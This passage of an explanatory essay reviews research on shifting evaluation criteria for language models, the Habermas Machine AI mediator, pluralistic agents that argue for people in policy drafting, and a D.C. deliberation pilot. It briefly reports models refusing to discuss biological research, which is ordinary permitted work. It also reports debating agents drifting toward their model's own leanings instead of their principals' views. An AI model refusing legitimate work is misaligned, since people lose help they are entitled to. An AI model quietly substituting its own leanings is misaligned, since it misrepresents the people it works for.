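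Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two had required every name the model picked out to be a proper noun, then decided that it was enough if most were. Participants also disagreed about what a ban on hashtags meant. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

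Participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool and might have settled on their criteria with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's output. If a new model made new kinds of mistakes, participants could change their criteria again.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) finds similar changes among domain experts and lay users, but questions whether they all reflect a better understanding of quality. Seeing certain outputs may just draw attention to the faults in those outputs. An official who reviews ten letters with clumsy greetings might prioritise greetings and overlook an error about appeal rights in the eleventh. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports that scientists' criteria for AI-generated research ideas changed between two rounds of rating. But each participant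 rated only one idea twice, and some ratings may have changed because the idea was familiar.

The largest study, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analysed 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers. Voters can prefer one answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. The study included only models whose developers had not changed them. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

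Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues think better models elsewhere had raised people's expectations. They found no increase in prompt difficulty on several measures, but the data did not include the prompts themselves, so they could have missed some changes. They also identified voters by network address, which several people may share.

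Voters' choices between the two answers were more stable. Among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend, so people had changed their standard for a good enough answer without changing their view of which model was better.

### When requirements have to stay fixed

An auditor needs a standard that the organisation set before the audit, and a contract can hold a supplier only to terms that both sides agreed. The supplier can never finish if the customer can add criteria after each delivery, and the contract offers the customer little protection if the supplier can persuade them to relax the criteria. The two participants who changed "every" to "most" may have corrected a rule that was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to fit what the model could do. Guerdan and colleagues saw signs that data scientists lowered their standards in this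 way when choosing what to predict. Amsterdam could tell that Smart Check had failed because it had written down its aims before the pilot.

Refusing all changes would cause a different problem, because a department that wrote its requirements before seeing any output may have left out the most important one. An agent could then pass every check while badly handling families sleeping on relatives' floors. The evidence on criteria drift supports reviewing sample outputs before signing a contract, when requirements are still easy to change. The parties could then keep the requirements unchanged for a set period and agree on who may change them afterwards. Replacing the underlying model should trigger a new review, since the new model may fail in ways nobody has seen.

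A requirement that depends on people's judgement can change even when its wording doesn't. "Staff must find at least 80% of letters acceptable" becomes harder to meet if staff become stricter, whereas "No letter may omit the right to appeal" stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that staff accept 85% of an agent's letters in January and 77% in December, so the supplier appears to have broken the contract. To check, the department could mix some of January's letters into December's batch without telling staff which are which. If staff now accept only 77% of the old letters too, their standard has probably risen and the agent is no worse. Chen and colleagues made a similar correction by using votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher voters had become, which removed most of the apparent decline in each model.

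A change of rule also affects people whose cases the agent has already decided. Shankar and colleagues compare criteria drift to teachers revising a marking scheme partway through a pile of scripts and then re-marking the earlier ones. If the official decides in May that families sleeping on a relative's floor count as homeless, a family the agent turned down in March because it had a relative's floor to sleep on has a good claim to a new decision. The department can find that family only if it has kept a dated record of each rule and of the cases the agent decided under it.

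## Experiments in which AI agents help draft policy

A public rule usually needs many people's agreement, which can take years to get. In the early 2000s, people in the United States began to worry that the system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair to some patients and overlooked how urgently others needed one. After 20 years of work, public consultations led to a new formula with ten variables. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses this case to examine whether AI could make such consultations faster. In some experiments, an AI mediator has drafted a statement for a group to approve. In others, AI agents have argued on behalf of individual people.

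### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator built largely at Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. In each session, groups of about five British adults considered three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants never spoke to one another. Each spent five minutes writing an opinion in private, and a language model used the opinions to write many candidate statements of the group's view. A second model predicted how each person would rank the candidates, and the system used the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election.

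Suppose five housing officials used the machine and it produced three candidates: all flats go to the neediest, most go to the neediest and a few by lottery, or all go by lottery. The model predicts that two officials would put strict need first and the lottery last, while two would do the reverse. The fifth would put the mixture first and strict need second. If only first choices counted, strict need and the lottery would tie with two votes each. The machine instead uses a ranked voting rule, such as the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. The mixture beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins even though only one official ranks it first.

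The participants then ranked the machine's best statements themselves and wrote private criticisms of the winner. The machine used these criticisms to draft new statements, which the participants also ranked. They preferred the revised winner to the original about two-thirds of the time. To test whether people simply favour a text they have worked on, the researchers gave another 245 participants some statements that took their criticisms into account and some that ignored them. These participants preferred the statements that used their criticisms.

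To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

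That lead is modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. The comparison also covers only first drafts, because the mediators had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. The machine's more practical advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

The groups also became less divided. If four of five members agree with a proposal and one disagrees, Tessler and colleagues score the group's agreement as 80% − 20% = 60 points. On average, agreement rose by about 8 points over a session. It did not rise among 372 people who read one another's opinions without a mediator. Views converged similarly when the group had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, so the cause may be judging a shared draft, regardless of who wrote it.

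People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. By the researchers' measure, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

In 2023, the researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for having fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Unlike a real citizens' assembly, the exercise included no expert testimony, and the machine does not check facts, so a misinformed group could agree on an inaccurate statement.

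### Whether agreement is the right aim

In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra warns that the system could become a "consensus machine". He doubts that people who interact only with software are deliberating at all, and notes that the researchers did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect those who disagreed with them. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the design narrows the scope of politics and gives people a secondary role. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe thinks AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe also says that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus.

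Like the objectives that Konya and colleagues put to a vote, a statement may win broad endorsement because it is too vague for anyone to oppose, and a vague statement would be hard to turn into a specification. The outside judges found the machine's statements informative, so vagueness probably doesn't explain all of their success. But nobody tested whether two developers who read the same statement would build the same system.

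Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every opinion in it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* treats the machine's statements as proposals that people may reject. It also suggests that a statement could set out where the group agrees and disagrees, which would give the next meeting an agenda. Such a statement would be more useful to the city than a bland compromise. If the officials agreed that families come before students but disagreed about people sleeping on relatives' floors, the council would know that it had to vote on the second question.

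*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that people with coherent but incompatible values on subjects such as abortion should not be expected to converge. It describes a prototype, CONSIDER, in which a language model presents a person with an opposing view to help her understand her own values better. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems should keep conflicts of value visible. A tool like CONSIDER might help a councillor explain why she ranks need first, but the council would still need a way to decide.

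The simulated election raises a separate fairness problem. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges that a model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who struggle to express their views or write in non-standard English. Participants rank the final statements themselves, but they can't choose one that a mistaken prediction has already eliminated.

### Agents that argue for a person

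AI mediation saves the mediator more time than it saves the participants. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that requires less of participants. An AI agent interviews a person about a policy and then argues for that person's views in a group chat with other agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and after every round a separate agent, the Policy Writer, drafts or revises the policy.

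The format is meant to remove some of the inequality of human meetings, where speaking time often depends on status and gender. The agents use aliases and take equal numbers of turns. They are told to attribute views to the person they represent and never to invent any. An agent can't accept a proposal on the person's behalf, but it may predict that the person would. It may also change its position if another agent refutes the person's reasons.

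The researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, ran three experiments. In the first two, language models played both the people and their agents. The researchers created 368 fictional people by sampling characteristics such as age, gender and occupation from the American population and having a model write a life story for each.

### Easy agreement on prose

In the first experiment, groups of five agents held 1,000 discussions about how to govern "swarms", in which many AI agents work together with little human direction. Each group had to produce three to ten rules. In 916 of the final policies, at least one rule required a human to approve some kind of action before the swarm took it. Thirty-five policies protected agents from penalties for reporting a problem, as whistleblowing laws protect employees.

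The Policy Writer could end a discussion after any round from the fifth to the twentieth, and it ended every one after the fifth because the agents had already agreed. Before the discussion, each fictional person had named the one rule they most wanted, and 90% of the time they found it in their group's final policy. But people also found their chosen rule 69% of the time in a policy by a group that had not included them, so most would have got what they asked for without a representative.

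One reason may be that, with five people and up to ten rules, the writer could include each person's first choice. Broad wording would also help, because people who disagree about which actions are risky can all support a rule that "a human must approve high-stakes actions". That rule leaves unclear whether a swarm at an online shop needs permission to refund a customer £500. The agreement might therefore last only until someone had to apply the rule, as with compromises that politicians preserve by leaving aims vague.

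The fictional people may also have been too easy to please, as Zhou and colleagues' simulated customers were. Real people might have argued about swarms for longer. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the other two.

To create a real conflict, Anthis and colleagues replaced the written rules with a budget. The agents had to divide 100% of the funding for a topic among four priorities. For privacy, these were requiring consent before companies use personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting as little data as possible, and giving people control of their data and payment for its use. An agent could now raise one priority's share only by lowering another's.

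The same change could expose a disagreement among councillors. All of them might support a policy that "prioritises need while making good use of every flat". But if each had to divide the 200 flats between the neediest households and those that would gain most, one might give 180 to the neediest and another 80. They could then debate which group should get the other 100.

But a budget shows people's preferences only among the options listed, and it doesn't make those options precise. For AI in biological research, one priority was to let scientists work "without tight restrictions and red tape", while another was to restrict such research tightly to make bioweapons harder to create. A budget that gives 25% to each supports opposite policies, and a scientist who reads it still can't tell which experiments are allowed. The percentages indicate how much people care about each aim, so they are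 closer to welfare weights than to requirements.

### What gives an agent more influence

The second experiment used budgets to measure how much influence each agent had. The researchers started 6,000 discussions with five agents each, and dropped 53 because models refused to discuss biological research. Before each discussion, every fictional person stated a preferred budget. The researchers compared it with the group's final budget using a similarity score,

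100 − ½(|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + |*a*₃ − *b*₃| + |*a*₄ − *b*₄|)

where each *a* is the percentage the person wanted for a priority and each *b* is the percentage the group gave it. Suppose a person wants to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the score is 80. In other words, 20% of the budget would have to move to give the person exactly what she wanted.

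Even someone with no agent in the discussion would usually score well, so a score of 80 is less impressive than it sounds. In a follow-up with another 6,000 discussions, people who had an agent in the discussion scored 75 on average. The same people averaged 69 when their preferences were compared with budgets from groups that had not included them. Having an agent therefore brought the budget about 6 points closer to a person's wishes.

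The researchers randomly varied the instructions each person gave the agent, the order in which agents spoke, and the model each agent ran on. The table gives effect sizes from the follow-up, which used only Google's Gemini models. The effects in the main experiment, which used models from five developers, were significant and in the same directions.

| Change | Effect on the similarity score |
|---|---|
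| Messages 10 words longer | +0.36 |
| One step less cooperative, on a scale from 1 to 10 | +0.34 |
| Agent argues for the person's exact percentages | +2.45 |
| Agent demands more than the person wants | +2.12 |
| Agent speaks one place later in each round | +0.44 |
| More analytical arguments | No significant effect |

These effects can add up. Message lengths ranged from 5 to 100 words, which makes a difference of about 3.4 points. Moving from the most to the least cooperative setting adds about 3.1, stating exact percentages adds 2.5, and speaking last instead of first adds about 1.8. If the effects are independent, an agent with every advantage would bring the result almost 11 points closer to its person's wishes than an agent with none, a larger difference than the average benefit of having a representative.

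Agents told to exaggerate waited for the first draft and then overstated what the person wanted. If the person wanted 60% for a priority and the draft gave it 40%, the agent would ask for 100%. Exaggerating gained less than asking for the true figure in the main experiment, and there was no significant difference in the follow-up. This is encouraging if we want people to instruct their agents honestly. But the instructions were mixed at random, so the result doesn't show what would happen if every agent exaggerated.

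An agent's influence also depended on its model. In the main experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, with no significant difference between GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Among the five Gemini models, more capable ones tended to do better, but only 1.3 points separated the best from the worst. Someone with a weak model could probably compensate with better instructions.

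### How people felt about being represented

For the third experiment, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses and recruited Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. They analysed the responses of 746 participants who passed an attention check. Each participant tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order and on different topics.

| Process | What the participant did | Who drafted the budget | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
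|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued in a group chat with four AI agents playing fictional people | The Policy Writer, during the discussion | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview to an agent, which then joined the discussion | The Policy Writer, during the discussion | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to the Policy Writer | The Policy Writer alone, using this interview and four with fictional people | 6.1 |

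People were most satisfied when they took part in the discussion themselves, less satisfied when pluralistic agents represented them, and least satisfied when a single AI did everything. On a questionnaire completed after each process, pluralistic agents scored 0.26 standardised units higher than the single AI, and direct discussion scored 0.38 higher than the single AI. Anthis and colleagues therefore report that pluralistic agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion.

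The 68% figure is the highest of the results from three measures of satisfaction. When people compared all three processes at the end of the study, the standardised differences were 0.33 and 0.57, so pluralistic agents recovered 58% of the gap. The averages in the table come from these comparisons. In ratings given during the processes, the differences were 0.08 and 0.20, so pluralistic agents recovered 40%. The order of preference was the same on all three measures.

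Pluralistic agents recovered 82% of the gap in fairness scores. The fairness questions covered, for example, how free of bias the process was and how much influence the person had over the outcome. Direct discussion scored slightly higher than pluralistic agents, but the difference was not statistically significant. People may therefore consider it fair for an agent to speak for them and still find it less satisfying than direct discussion.

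Poor representation doesn't seem to explain the gap in satisfaction. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and their answers on this point accounted for almost none of the gap. Some comments suggest that participants missed having control. One wrote, "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". Others found it hard to keep up with the AI agents when they had to argue for themselves.

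People also changed their minds more when they took part themselves. On average, their preferred budgets moved by 15.4 percentage points during direct discussion and 13.9 points when an agent represented them. The 1.5-point difference is statistically significant but small. Some of the movement in both cases may be noise, because people asked twice to divide 100 points among four priorities would probably give slightly different answers.

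These results concern people's feelings and opinions about each process. They don't show whether direct discussion or an agent produced a final budget closer to what the person had wanted. The similarity score measured that closeness for fictional people.

### Unequal agents and absent people

If longer and less cooperative messages bring more influence, people who know this can tell their agents to write that way. In the third experiment, participants with less cooperative agents were more favourable than average towards being represented by an agent rather than discussing the policy directly. Each person therefore has a reason to want a stubborn agent, although a group of stubborn agents might never agree. Anthis and colleagues accept that someone could use these effects to manipulate a policy, and 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

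They reply that unequal influence can sometimes be fair, since some people have stronger or more detailed views on a subject. They also suggest, but have not tested, "speaking budgets", which would limit how many times each agent can speak but let it choose when. An organiser could go further by giving every agent the same word limit, making them equally cooperative, and changing the speaking order in each round. People who already know what they want and can state it in exact percentages would still have an advantage, although elicitation is partly meant to help people who don't yet know.

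In the third experiment's direct discussions, each participant argued with four AI agents playing fictional people, so the study doesn't compare agents with an ordinary public meeting. It also never brought together agents representing several real people. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans, but they had not tried such a discussion. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and do not claim that the fictional people accurately predict human behaviour.

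Groups of AI agents may also lose some of the disagreement they are supposed to represent. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with different political positions drifted towards the underlying model's leanings as they debated. If most residents' agents in a city ran on the same model, the resulting policy could reflect the model's leanings more than the residents' views.

The critics' objections to the Habermas Machine apply even more strongly here, because people no longer read or criticise the drafts. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object to treating democracy's problems as solvable by technology. Anthis and colleagues answer that agents should amplify people's participation rather than replace it. They think agents are most useful where direct discussion is impractical, such as on technical subjects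 that take a lot of training to understand, or where a government or company can't share confidential information with the public.

This reply has some force, since a citizen represented by an agent has more say than one nobody consults. But the agents would then be working on the subjects where people are least able to check on them. Participants in the experiment gave feedback during their agents' discussions, and one complained that an agent had been "steamrolled". A resident whose agent discussed confidential police data could not read the transcript, and might never find out if the same thing had happened. The experiment did not cover technical or confidential subjects.

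The agents can't accept proposals on anyone's behalf, so a public body could let the people the agents represent vote on the final draft. The vote would at least show whether people accept the result, but voters would need to understand the draft, which would take some of the effort the agents were meant to save.

### A trial in Washington, D.C.

None of these experiments involved officials who had to carry out the result. The closest to a government trial is Washington, D.C.'s use of Deliberation.io, an online platform for public discussion. Residents speak for themselves, so it is closer to mediation than to representation by agents. The city's technology office, OCTO, announced that it would use the platform to gather feedback around a public meeting on AI in July 2025. It ran the pilot with groups from Stanford and MIT.

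StateScoop reported after four months that residents were answering one main question: "How much should DC Government be involved in supporting AI innovation?" They could read other people's answers, vote on them and respond to follow-up questions, all anonymously. The city's chief technology officer, Stephen Miller, said this let people refine their views as they encountered other views.

The partners promised to collect and analyse data and publish a report. Edinger reported in Government Technology that the city would decide on wider use after seeing the results. No evaluation appears to have been published. The available accounts describe what residents could do on the platform, but do not measure whether it changed their views, whom it left out or whether it affected a decision.

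In its slides, OCTO summarises feedback from residents without saying whether it came through Deliberation.io. Residents wanted plain language, secure data and government websites that work together. OCTO writes that this feedback "validates" a $4.5 million investment in modernising the city's web portals. The feedback may support the investment, but residents who want better websites have not said that they would choose them over other uses of the money.

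The main question on the platform has the same weakness, because a resident can answer that the government should be heavily involved in AI without giving up anything. The city could add a question like the one in the budget experiments, asking people to divide the $4.5 million between, for example, better websites, translation services and staff to answer the phone. Officials would then learn what residents were willing to give up for a better website, but would still have to decide what the website should do.
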